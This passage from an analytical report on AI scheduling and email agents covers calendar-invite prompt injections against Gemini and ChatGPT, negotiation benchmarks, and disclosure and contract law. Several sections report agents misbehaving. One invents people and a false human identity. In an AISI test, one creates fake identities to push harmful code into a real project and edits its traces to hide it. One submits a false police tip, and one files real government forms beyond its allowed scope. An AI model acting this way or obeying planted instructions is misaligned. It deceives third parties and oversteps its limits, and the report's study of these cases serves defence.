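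In this way the researchers switched on a boiler, opened windows, started a Zoom call that streamed the victim's video and sent the titles of six meetings to an outside website. They also deleted an event at random. The attacks that launched other apps worked only on Android phones.

The paper lists 14 attack scenarios. For one of them, planting disinformation in Gemini's long-term memory, it relies on someone else's earlier demonstration. Its discussion of phishing and of a self-spreading worm is based mainly on the results of the other attacks.

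Nassi and colleagues rated each scenario by combining its likelihood with its possible harm. They considered nearly all of them very likely, because an attacker needed only a laptop, the victim's email address and less than a day's preparation, and the victim only had to ask a routine question. They rated four scenarios critical (streaming video, opening windows, stealing emails and the worm), two very high and four high. They reported that 73% were rated high or worse, but their list shows ten out of 14, or 71%.

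The study rated deleting an event only medium because the owner can easily restore it. That is reasonable for private users, who were the study's focus, but at a firm that hosts meetings with customers, a missing event may go unnoticed until a customer is waiting on a call.

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. In a response printed in the paper, Google said it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, improved its removal of suspicious links and deployed a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. It reran the original attacks and many variations, and concluded that the defences worked. The researchers estimate that five countermeasures they propose could together cut the risks to between very low and medium, but they did not test this by attacking a protected system.

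### The ChatGPT demonstration

In September 2025 Eito Miyamura, founder of the security company EdisonWatch, demonstrated a similar attack on ChatGPT. OpenAI had just added support for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting a model to services such as email and calendars. According to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT’s Calendar Integration Can Be Exploited to Steal Emails*, Miyamura's invitation contained instructions for ChatGPT to search the victim's inbox for sensitive information and email it to the attacker. The attack began when the victim asked ChatGPT to check their calendar and help them prepare for the day, even if they hadn't accepted the invitation.

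EdisonWatch didn't report the finding to OpenAI, because it considered this a known type of weakness that wasn't specific to ChatGPT. The demonstration relied on a connection available only in developer mode, and the user had to approve ChatGPT's actions by hand. Miyamura argued that approval offers weak protection, since people tire of the requests and keep clicking "approve", though he didn't measure how often they do. His objection also applies to Google's confirmations. It is strongest when an assistant asks for approval of every action, because the one dangerous request then looks like all the others.

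### What the fixes left open

Google's 2025 defences did not stop the next calendar attack. In January 2026 the security company Miggo reported that it had planted instructions in an event's description. When the victim asked Gemini about their schedule, it created a new event and wrote a summary of the victim's private meetings into it, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*. Dataconomy (2026) adds that in many company set-ups the other participants could read the summary, and that a separate model Google used to detect malicious prompts missed the attack. Gemini gave the victim a harmless answer, such as that the slot was free. Android Authority reports that Google has since added protections against this attack.

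Here, the information leaked through the creation of a calendar event. That looks like ordinary calendar work, so a list of sensitive actions that covers sending email and opening windows could easily omit it. Google was not alone in still having problems. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days that July, all through the same underlying flaw.

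*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that no filter can completely solve prompt injection, because whether an action is authorised depends on facts outside the message. It gives the example of an email asking an agent to confirm a meeting with an important client who has supposedly been waiting since Monday and may take their business elsewhere. The agent should probably confirm if this is true, but the same email is an attack if an attacker made the story up.

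If the agent cannot tell the two situations apart, it must confirm with the same probability, *p*, in both. It falls for the attack with probability *p* and fails the real client with probability 1 − *p*, so reducing one error rate increases the other by the same amount.

The proof doesn't show that agents will always face such a pair of situations. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this depends on what the agent can check. If it can look the client up in a customer database or ask its operator, it may be able to tell the two situations apart. The "always" in the title is therefore most convincing for an agent that has to act alone on claims from strangers, which is roughly what a fully autonomous scheduling agent does.

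They also tested the argument on an email assistant whose user had allowed it only to read. When ordinary emails claimed some authority, an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent a message it shouldn't have in 0.67% of cases. After an attacking model repeatedly rewrote the emails, the attack succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The model's most common trick was to quote an invented earlier message from the user in the thread. It could see the assistant's standing instructions, which a stranger normally can't, so the figure probably overstates the danger from an ordinary attacker. But the finished emails also worked unchanged on other models, including GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases.

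Agents also overstepped when nobody was attacking them. In 100 further scenarios, a colleague asked the agent to do something it was allowed to do and, in the same thread, to send an outsider a reply the user hadn't approved. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had stated that external messages needed sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Operators can easily add this instruction, but 12% is still too high for it to be the only safeguard.

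### One invitation, two calendars

Suppose a stranger invites Ruth's firm to a "supplier review" on Thursday at ten. In the description, the stranger has written that any assistant reading it should send the week's appointments to an outside address and add the firm's customers to the meeting.

If the invitation goes to Ruth's calendar, which her agent can use through delegated access, the known-senders setting may keep it out. If it gets in, Ruth might notice it and delete it before the agent reads it. But if she asks the agent about her week first, the agent can see her whole calendar, including perhaps a medical appointment or an interview with a job candidate. Anything the agent sends goes out in her name.

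If the invitation goes to Ada Finch, the firm's agent with its own account, there is less to steal, because Ada's calendar holds only Ada's own meetings and whatever colleagues have shared. But the invitation is more likely to get onto the calendar. Google treats people the owner has dealt with before as known senders, and Ada's job is to answer strangers, so an attacker could send a polite enquiry, wait for a reply and then send the invitation.

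A malicious invitation may also go unnoticed, since people rarely browse a calendar that isn't theirs. The attacks on Gemini and ChatGPT began when a person asked a question, but the firm may have set Ada to read each invitation as it arrives. Nassi and colleagues warned that applications which process incoming data automatically could be vulnerable to attacks that need no action from the victim.

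If Ada follows the instructions, the customers get an invitation from a real account on the firm's domain that passes the usual email checks. They may keep the hour free or follow a link in the description. A separate calendar therefore protects Ruth's privacy fairly well, but does little to protect the people the agent can write to.

Geene recommends that an agent check the organiser's address first and that the software hide descriptions from domains the firm hasn't approved. Titles would still get through, because an agent can't do much scheduling without them. The approved list also suits an internal assistant better than Ada, because most of Ada's new contacts won't be on it. Geene would also leave every acceptance and new event to a person, which would take a few seconds per invitation. For Ada, the firm could allow acceptances during certain hours but hold outgoing messages and invitations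 for approval, as AI Digest could have done with the Village's emails. The hold would stop the invitation to the customers even if the model had followed the hidden instructions.

### When the agent simply says yes

An attacker who receives an automatic acceptance learns that software is reading the calendar, which is one reason Geene wants people rather than software to answer invitations. If the sender is honest, the acceptance creates a commitment, and the organiser may book a room because of it.

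Microsoft's Copilot assistant can send such replies from a person's own Outlook account. In *How to get Copilot to stop automatically accepting your manager's meetings?*, Koskela (2026) describes clicking on a pop-up that offered to answer invitations for him. Copilot then accepted his manager's meetings before he could intervene. He found no settings page that listed the rule, and when he asked Copilot about its instructions, it refused to discuss them. He eventually found he could change the rule by asking Copilot about "email triage". This is one user's account from November 2026, told partly as a joke, and Koskela doesn't know whether anyone else has had the problem. His manager had no way to know that the acceptances came from a rule rather than from Koskela.

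An agent with its own calendar may also accept an invitation because that calendar is free, even though the person who would attend is busy. If Ada accepts a Thursday meeting when Ruth will be on a plane, the organiser will reasonably expect someone from the firm to come, and nobody may be available. The agent should check the calendar of the person who will attend, or answer "tentative" until that person agrees.

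### How well agents negotiate a meeting time

Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents act in their users' interests. In its calendar tasks, an assistant is told how much its user likes each time slot and negotiates with another agent whose preferences are the reverse. At least three slots suit both calendars, but the other agent always opens by asking for a time when the user is busy. Microsoft Research tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on these tasks.

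The assistants almost always booked a meeting, but on average the time was closer to the other side's preference than to their user's. In one example, GPT-4.1 accepted the first proposal without checking and double-booked its user. Telling the agents to consult every source and press for the best outcome raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 but barely helped GPT-4.1. When the other agent tried to manipulate them, all the models except Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely refused to deal with it.

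Microsoft Research also reports that the models combined a careful process with a good outcome, meaning a score of at least 0.5, in more than half of the calendar tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 90%, which is hard to reconcile with an average score below the midpoint unless the two results come from different sets of instructions. The finding that agents concede too much is therefore less certain for calendars than for the benchmark's price negotiations, where nearly all the gains went to the seller.

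Agents also have trouble when they are all trying to cooperate. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gave five agents private calendars and had them arrange five meetings, each between three of the agents. Across seven models, the agents scheduled between 77% and 93% of their meetings when all existing appointments mattered equally, and between 77% and 84% when some mattered more than others. A meeting counted only if all three agents entered it in their calendars for the same time, so some failures could leave people expecting different times.

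Agents that revealed little about their users' calendars protected privacy but sometimes made the schedule worse. GPT-5.4 Mini revealed less than most models, but when some changes were more disruptive than others, it caused by far the most unnecessary disruption to its user's plans. Zou and colleagues explain that agents can't share the burden fairly if they don't know how much a change would disrupt the others. The groups mixed different models, so each model's results also depend partly on its partners.

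Training may help more than instructions do. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that leading models often gave up a contested position after little resistance, which they attribute to training that rewards being agreeable. They trained a small, four-billion-parameter model on six kinds of negotiation, including calendar scheduling. It averaged 0.627 across all six, slightly ahead of GPT-4.1 (0.625) and GPT-5.2 (0.613). The model was tested on the same kinds of task it had practised, so the result shows that a small model can learn to defend its position in these games, but not that it would do so with a real customer.

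An agent that negotiates better isn't always a better assistant, either. Microsoft Research's scoring treats every requester alike, but Microsoft Research acknowledges that pushing too hard for a convenient slot could damage a relationship with, say, a senior executive. If Omar is Ruth's most important supplier, she may prefer an agent that gives him the time he asks for.

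## Agents taken for people, and agents that claimed to be people

Omar might bargain differently over a meeting time if he knew that "Ada Finch" was software. In the 2010s x.ai and Google built assistants that people could easily take for human. In 2025 an agent that ran a small shop for Anthropic told customers it would deliver their goods in person, apparently because it was confused. In July 2026 an agent in a British government test invented several people to pressure a programmer. That month, one of Anthropic's models also told the Philadelphia police that it might have seen a murder suspect.

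### A scheduling assistant with a surname

x.ai, a New York company founded in 2014, sold a scheduling assistant called Amy Ingram, whose initials hinted at what it was. (Elon Musk's xAI is a different company.) A customer who wanted a meeting copied Amy's address into an email to the guest. Amy then wrote to the guest from that address, proposed times, interpreted the answers and sent the invitation. Customers who preferred a man's name could have Andrew Ingram instead.

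Amy's signature mentioned artificial intelligence, but some guests missed it, and press reports at the time described people asking Amy out on dates. The confusion did little practical harm because the customer had started the email thread. A guest who thought Amy was human still knew whose assistant Amy was and whom to contact if the meeting went wrong.

Guests who did read the signature could wrongly assume that only software would read their emails. Ellen Huet of Bloomberg reported in *The Humans Hiding Behind the Chatbots* (2016) that x.ai employed people to read emails and correct the software's interpretation of them. A guest who turned down Thursday because of a hospital appointment might have said less about it if they had known that a stranger could read the message.

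x.ai closed the service in 2021. It had given Amy a human name on purpose, and it could have prevented most of the confusion by putting the disclosure in the first line of each email.

### Duplex and the demand for disclosure

In May 2018, Google played recordings of two phone calls at its annual developer conference. In one, Duplex, a system Google had built to make bookings by phone, called a hair salon in a woman's voice to book an appointment for "a client". It said "um" and "mm-hmm" at natural moments, and the receptionist gave no sign of realising that she was talking to software.

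Google's engineers explained that the hesitations made the speech sound natural and signalled that the system was still processing an answer. Critics objected that the hesitations also helped to deceive the person who answered the phone. The receptionist had less chance than Amy's guests to recognise the caller as software, because a call has no signature to reread and requires an immediate response.

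Within days, Google promised that Duplex would disclose that it was automated. When Google let journalists try it that June, Duplex introduced itself as Google's automated booking service and said it was recording the call. This one-sentence disclosure at the start of the call met the main objection, and Duplex could still make bookings.

As with Amy, people did some of the work. Google told the New York Times in 2019 that humans started about a quarter of the calls and stepped in during about 15% of the rest. People were therefore involved in roughly 36% of calls.

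### The shopkeeper that promised to deliver in person

x.ai and Google had decided how human their assistants would seem. Nobody at Anthropic asked the agent in its *Project Vend* (2025) to pass for a person. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over the chat service Slack. People from Andon Labs did the physical work.

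On 31 March 2025 Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius responded irritably and threatened to find another supplier. It then claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home address in the cartoon The Simpsons.

The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius became alarmed and tried several times to email Anthropic's security staff. It eventually noticed that it was April Fools' Day. It then wrote in its notes that it had met with security staff, who explained that somebody had modified it as a joke to believe it was human. That meeting hadn't happened either,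 but Claudius repeated the explanation to staff and went back to running the shop.

Anthropic did not know what had caused this. It noted that the set-up was somewhat deceptive, because it presented Slack to Claudius as email. However, Claudius had been told in its instructions that it was a digital agent. The April Fools' story got into Claudius's notes, and Claudius treated it as true from then on, as had happened with the AI Village's imaginary mailing list. This time, though, the false memory ended the trouble.

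The promise to deliver in person went to employees of the company that made the model, who immediately knew it was false. An ordinary customer who was promised delivery at noon by email might have waited for it. If the customer then complained, an agent that sincerely believed it was a person couldn't be relied on to tell them it was an AI. An operator could guard against this by having the mail software add a fixed AI disclosure to each message after the model has written it, so that the disclosure doesn't depend on what the model believes about itself.

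### Invented people in a security test

Claudius gained nothing by claiming to be human, but in the summer of 2026 another agent created false identities because they might help it finish a task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the case that August in its *Incident Report*.

AISI ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models, asking agents to find protected data on a simulated network. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

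In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent files and messages directly to people outside the test. One recipient suspected the code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment.

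The network in the exercise was simulated, but the project, the maintainer and the people who received the messages were real. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or forbidden them to do so. In some runs AISI had also set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed it couldn't succeed without going beyond its assignment. These mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

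The agent may have thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. The technical report, which Willison quotes, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. This matters a good deal for judging the model, since lying to a character in a game is different from lying to a real person, but the maintainer had to deal with the same messages either way.

A maintainer would normally count support from several contributors as some evidence for a change. Here, all the support came from one agent, so the number of supporters was not evidence, and the maintainer did well to judge the code itself. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on somebody being vigilant.

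The figures don't measure a rate of deception. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5's 17 came from the other nine, or about one in five of the 43 runs with that model. But most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and few involved a fake person. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages for others working on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

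Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* gives a reason to think that such tests overstate the danger to the public. Security exercises reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and evaluators run them many thousands of times with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's released models generally have filters that block activity such as writing malware. Those filters might well have stopped the harmful code that was the reason for the deception. They would be less likely to catch the deception on its own, because a friendly comment from an invented contributor contains no malware.

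AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system. It stopped every run within an hour. It later worked with GitHub, where the agent had approached the project, to remove what the agent had left there and notify the users it had dealt with. Until then, the maintainer had no way to know that a government institute was running the accounts. AISI turned down interview requests, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, so the public account is largely AISI's own. AISI plans an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

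### A false witness and twenty visa applications

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed further cases from its own tests, some involving government websites. In one case, it had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that one of the pages asked the public for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia.

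Haiku filled in and submitted the form. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," named the street given on the page, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* has the full wording. Haiku left the name and contact fields empty, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, so detectives couldn't have replied.

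Anthropic believes that Haiku was producing sample text for its task and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. That is plausible, since a model trying to deceive the police would probably have given a name. But the text submitted through the police form was a first-person memory of a street, which only a human witness could have, and nothing in the submission showed that it was an example.

Haiku's instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). A model could easily classify a short, polite message as not destructive. Whoever wrote the instructions was probably thinking of damage to websites, not of what a false statement might do to its readers.

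Haiku sent the tip at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. The website's system marked it as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic found the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the delay unacceptable. They had the submission in their records all along but didn't know that an AI had written it until Anthropic told them.

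The same disclosure describes an unreleased model that Anthropic had asked to fill in a practice version of a government form. When the practice version wouldn't open, or the model accidentally closed it, the model went to the real website and submitted the real form. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that this happened several times in the same evaluation.

Anthropic didn't name the agency. A State Department official separately said that an Anthropic test model had submitted 20 applications for temporary visas, according to *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), an article on PJ Media, a partisan American site. These may be the same incidents, but the accounts don't establish that. The applications were incomplete, as Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* notes, and the department processed none of them.

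The sources also disagree on the dates. PJ Media puts 19 of the applications in August 2025 and one in May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts all 20 in 2026, one in May and 19 in August. PJ Media cites the State Department, while the Greek article relies on foreign press reports, so the earlier date is slightly more likely. If that date is right, most of the applications went undisclosed for more than a year.

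Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact", which seems a fair description of what happened, but a spam filter and incomplete forms were much of the reason. An agent with its own mailbox could have put an address in the contact field and answered a detective's questions, and each answer would have made the witness more convincing.

Engadget reports that Anthropic has dropped some of the tests, moved others to offline copies of websites and built tools to detect and block such behaviour. According to HuffPost Greece, the company has also cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards work reliably. Removing access is more dependable than a longer list of forbidden actions, because a model can't submit a form to a website it can't reach, but it isn't an option for an agent whose job is to write to strangers.

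The Trump administration's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". PJ Media points out that the force named no penalty for companies that don't.

### What the EU requires, and of whom

Disclosure laws deal mainly with the kind of mistake that x.ai and Google caused by design. The most general is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act. Its first paragraph requires providers to design AI systems meant to interact directly with people so that these people are clearly informed, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI.

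The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted that year postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems and gave makers of existing content generators more time to add machine-readable marks, but did not change this date.

There is an exception if the use of AI is obvious to someone who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", given the circumstances. A talking robot in a shop would probably qualify, but an invitation from Ada Finch would not. It comes from an ordinary name at a real company, and its technical fields describe the sender as an individual by default, so even an observant recipient like Omar would see no sign that Ada is an AI. If Ruth's firm and Omar's are both in the EU, he should learn this from the invitation itself, because that is the first contact.

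It is less clear who has to tell him. Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. If Ruth's firm buys Ada as a finished product, the provider is the vendor, which could comply by building a notice into every message. If the firm assembles Ada from a language model and a rented mailbox, the firm is probably the provider. Article 50 doesn't exempt open-source software, so building Ada on OpenClaw wouldn't avoid the duty.

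Suppose the vendor includes a notice and Ruth's firm deletes it because it looks untidy. The first paragraph of Article 50 puts no duty on a business that only uses the system. Other paragraphs bind users, but they concern matters such as deepfakes and published text on matters of public interest. Consumer law might help a misled private customer, but Omar is a supplier. The vendor could close most of this gap by making the notice impossible to remove. It would have good reason to, since a provider can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for a breach (for a large company, whichever is higher).

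The rule is harder to apply when an agent has delegated access. If Ruth reads and sends an invitation that her agent drafted, Omar is dealing with Ruth. But if the agent sends it and handles his replies while she is on a plane, he is interacting with an AI under a real person's name, and the purpose of the rule applies at least as strongly. A vendor could reasonably argue about the cases in between, such as when Ruth approves ten messages at once without opening them.

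### California's narrower rule

California passed a law on bots in September 2018, a few months after the Duplex demonstration, and it took effect in July 2019. Unlike Article 50, it binds whoever uses the bot. It prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity. The ban applies only if the user also intends to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a commercial transaction or influence a vote. A user who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable under the law.

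Ada's invitation would almost certainly be legal without a label. Ruth's firm may have been careless about the name without meaning to mislead anyone, and the content is true, since there is a meeting on Thursday. The law also defines "online" in terms of public-facing websites and applications, which doesn't obviously include an email to one person. It wouldn't have covered Duplex's call to the salon, because that took place by telephone.

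The law defines a bot as an account whose actions are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". Amy Ingram might have fallen outside that definition because x.ai's employees did part of the work. An operator today could make a similar argument if a person approves each message, although an account supervised that closely is less likely to need regulating.

Lawmakers had a reason to keep the rule narrow. A broad duty to label automated accounts could cover harmless jokes and art projects, and in the United States it would invite a free-speech challenge. The law therefore covers bots that sell or campaign dishonestly, but not ordinary correspondence.

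### Whether agent products disclose by default

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which provides the broadest evidence on current practice, examined 30 widely used agent products. Most had no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI. Some web-browsing agents were built to look like human visitors to websites.

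The index relies mainly on public documentation, so a product may disclose more than its maker has documented. It describes products as they were around the end of 2025, before Article 50 applied. Many of these products browse or write code and rarely write to strangers. Sending real invitations from each product and checking what arrived would give better evidence on email and calendars.

Sellers have a financial reason not to disclose that an agent is a machine. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A chatbot that didn't disclose it was a machine sold as much as skilled human staff. When the same chatbot disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80%, and customers rated it as less knowledgeable and less caring. The calls were about loans, and attitudes may have changed since,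 so the effect on a meeting invitation in 2026 could be much smaller. But a vendor that discloses while its competitors don't may lose business, which is a good argument for requiring all of them to disclose.

### What a label leaves out

Even a clear AI label doesn't show whose AI sent the message, which is why MJ Rathbun's openness about being an AI was of so little use to Scott Shambaugh. Amy Ingram's guests were better off in this respect, even if they took Amy for a human, because they knew which customer Amy was working for.

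Article 50 has the same limit. A vendor can satisfy its first paragraph with the words "AI assistant", and that paragraph doesn't require the operator's name or a way to reach a person. Omar would learn that he shouldn't expect to meet Ada, but not whether Ruth knows about the meeting or who will come if she doesn't.

An operator can also label only the accounts it controls. Ruth's firm can add a notice to everything that leaves Ada's mailbox, but AISI couldn't have labelled the invented contributors, because the agent created those identities itself during the test. A fraudster can also add "AI assistant" to a false name, and the label may help the deception by explaining why the supposed colleague never answers the phone.

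## Who is bound when an agent makes a promise

Omar can learn from a label that Ada Finch is software, but he may care more about whether he can hold Ruth's firm to Ada's promises. The best-known decision on such promises came from a Canadian small-claims tribunal in 2024 and concerned a chatbot on an airline's website. The chatbot had no account of its own, but operators of AI agents could easily face the same argument.

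### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, under which the airline accepted no applications after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada didn't refund the difference. A representative of the airline admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

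Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, where tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers found that an airline owes its customers such a duty and that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also found it reasonable to rely on the chatbot, since customers had no reason to think that one part of the website was more trustworthy than another.

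The decision became famous for Air Canada's argument that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The airline didn't explain why. Rivers took the argument to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. The wording is his, so accounts in which the airline claimed that its chatbot was a legal person are slightly overstated. He rejected the argument in a few sentences, reasoning that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

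Rivers awarded Moffatt the difference between what they had paid and what the bereavement fare would have cost, which he put at $650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to 812.02 Canadian dollars. (His own figures actually give a difference of $670.88. He made two arithmetic slips of ten dollars each, both against Moffatt.)

### What a small-claims decision settles

The decision required Air Canada to pay Moffatt, but other judges don't have to follow it. Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision, but calls it a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for academic lawyers, Hedley (2024) described it as a low-level decision that analysed the problem "rather superficially".

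The airline's weak case also limits what others can learn from the result. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. It relied on contract terms that it never produced, so Rivers didn't have to decide whether they excluded liability. A company that produces its terms may get a different result, though Low (2024), replying to Hedley, asked whether such terms would have held up against a consumer.

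Moffatt won compensation for a false statement about an existing policy. Tribunal member Rivers didn't have to decide whether a chatbot could make a new contract on Air Canada's behalf, as an agent does when it orders lunch for 50 people. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law, which dealt with companies' liability for pre-programmed tools. That earlier law is a better guide than the Moffatt decision to who must pay for an agent's order.

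### Why an AI agent isn't an agent in law

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and can change the principal's legal position, for example by signing a contract. Human agents owe their principals duties, and anyone they harm can sue them. A language model owns nothing and can't take on legal duties or be sued. Lawmakers have therefore mostly treated software as a tool and attributed its actions to whoever uses it.

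The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, takes this approach in the United States. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Such programs can form a contract even if no human on either side knew about it at the time. In an example from the official commentary, a computer sends a purchase order when stock runs low, and the order counts as the act of the person whose computer sent it. The drafters had fixed programs in mind, but they foresaw software that might learn and write its own instructions, and they expected courts to adapt the definition.

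The Act also helps people who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's software. One state's version of the rule is the Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*. Suppose Omar is the one buying from Ruth's firm this time, and he types 100 crates when he means 10. He can get out of the order if Ada gave him no chance to prevent or correct the error, provided he tells the firm promptly, takes reasonable steps to return the crates and hasn't used them. If Ada had asked him to confirm the quantity and he had done so, the rule wouldn't help him.

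The firm can't use this rule if Ada makes the mistake. If Ada orders 100 crates when Ruth wanted 10, the firm has to rely on any error-checking procedure it agreed with the seller or on the ordinary law of mistake.

### The international model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is a template with no legal force until a country enacts it. The text expressly covers systems that don't always give the same output. In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality.

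If the parties have agreed how to attribute a system's actions, their agreement applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who used the system to perform it, even if the outcome was unexpected. The guide suggests several ways to identify that person, such as asking who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited. It treats attribution separately from liability, so identifying the person behind an order does not settle what that person owes.

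An optional article prevents the other party from relying on an action that the user couldn't reasonably have expected, if the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If Ada orders one box of paper from Omar for £50,000, Omar should realise that something is wrong. But if a fraudster plants instructions in Ada's mailbox and Ada orders paper from Omar at a normal price, Omar has no reason to suspect anything. The article then doesn't protect the firm, however unexpected the order was. This seems right, since the firm, unlike Omar, can limit what Ada orders.

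### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

A person who receives an absurd offer can suspect a mistake, but when two programs make a contract, people might not see the offer until afterwards. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) dealt with this problem in *Quoine v B2C2*.

In April 2017 the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine failed to make necessary changes to some of its systems, and few offers were left on the exchange. Its software then closed out some customers' positions and bought the cryptocurrency ether for them at the best available price. The offers came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program was set to sell ether for 10 bitcoin each when the market was nearly empty. This was about 250 times the normal rate, according to Asia Law Network. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued because the exchange's terms made completed trades irreversible.

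Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the customers had bought by mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known and behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the court asked whether the programmer of its software knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept the price, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that. He had included the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, so Quoine lost.

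Low and another academic, Eliza Mik, had criticised the trial judgment for expecting a programmer to know about a future mistake. The appeal court answered that the programmer needed only to foresee the type of mistake. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* notes that the trial judge had looked only at the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the software, while the appeal court also considered what he learned later, up to the moment of the contract. Someone who discovers that a counterparty's system is broken and leaves their own program running to profit from it therefore can't rely on not having known about the fault when the program was written.

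Four judges formed the majority, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). The fifth, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine undo the trades, because any reasonable trader who saw those prices would have recognised a serious error. His approach would be easier to apply to AI agents, since a court wouldn't have to find out what a programmer was thinking.

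The majority's approach relies on the programs being deterministic. The same input always produces the same output, so a judge could trace a trade back to the programmer's decision. A language model may answer the same email in different ways, and nobody programmed the price it offers. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers how the Singapore rules would apply to such systems when no human is involved. The closest equivalent to the programmer is probably the operator, whose instructions a court can read. If Ruth had told Ada to look for suppliers whose agents misprice goods, that would be good evidence against the firm, but an instruction to "get good prices" would show very little.

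### What a job title could do

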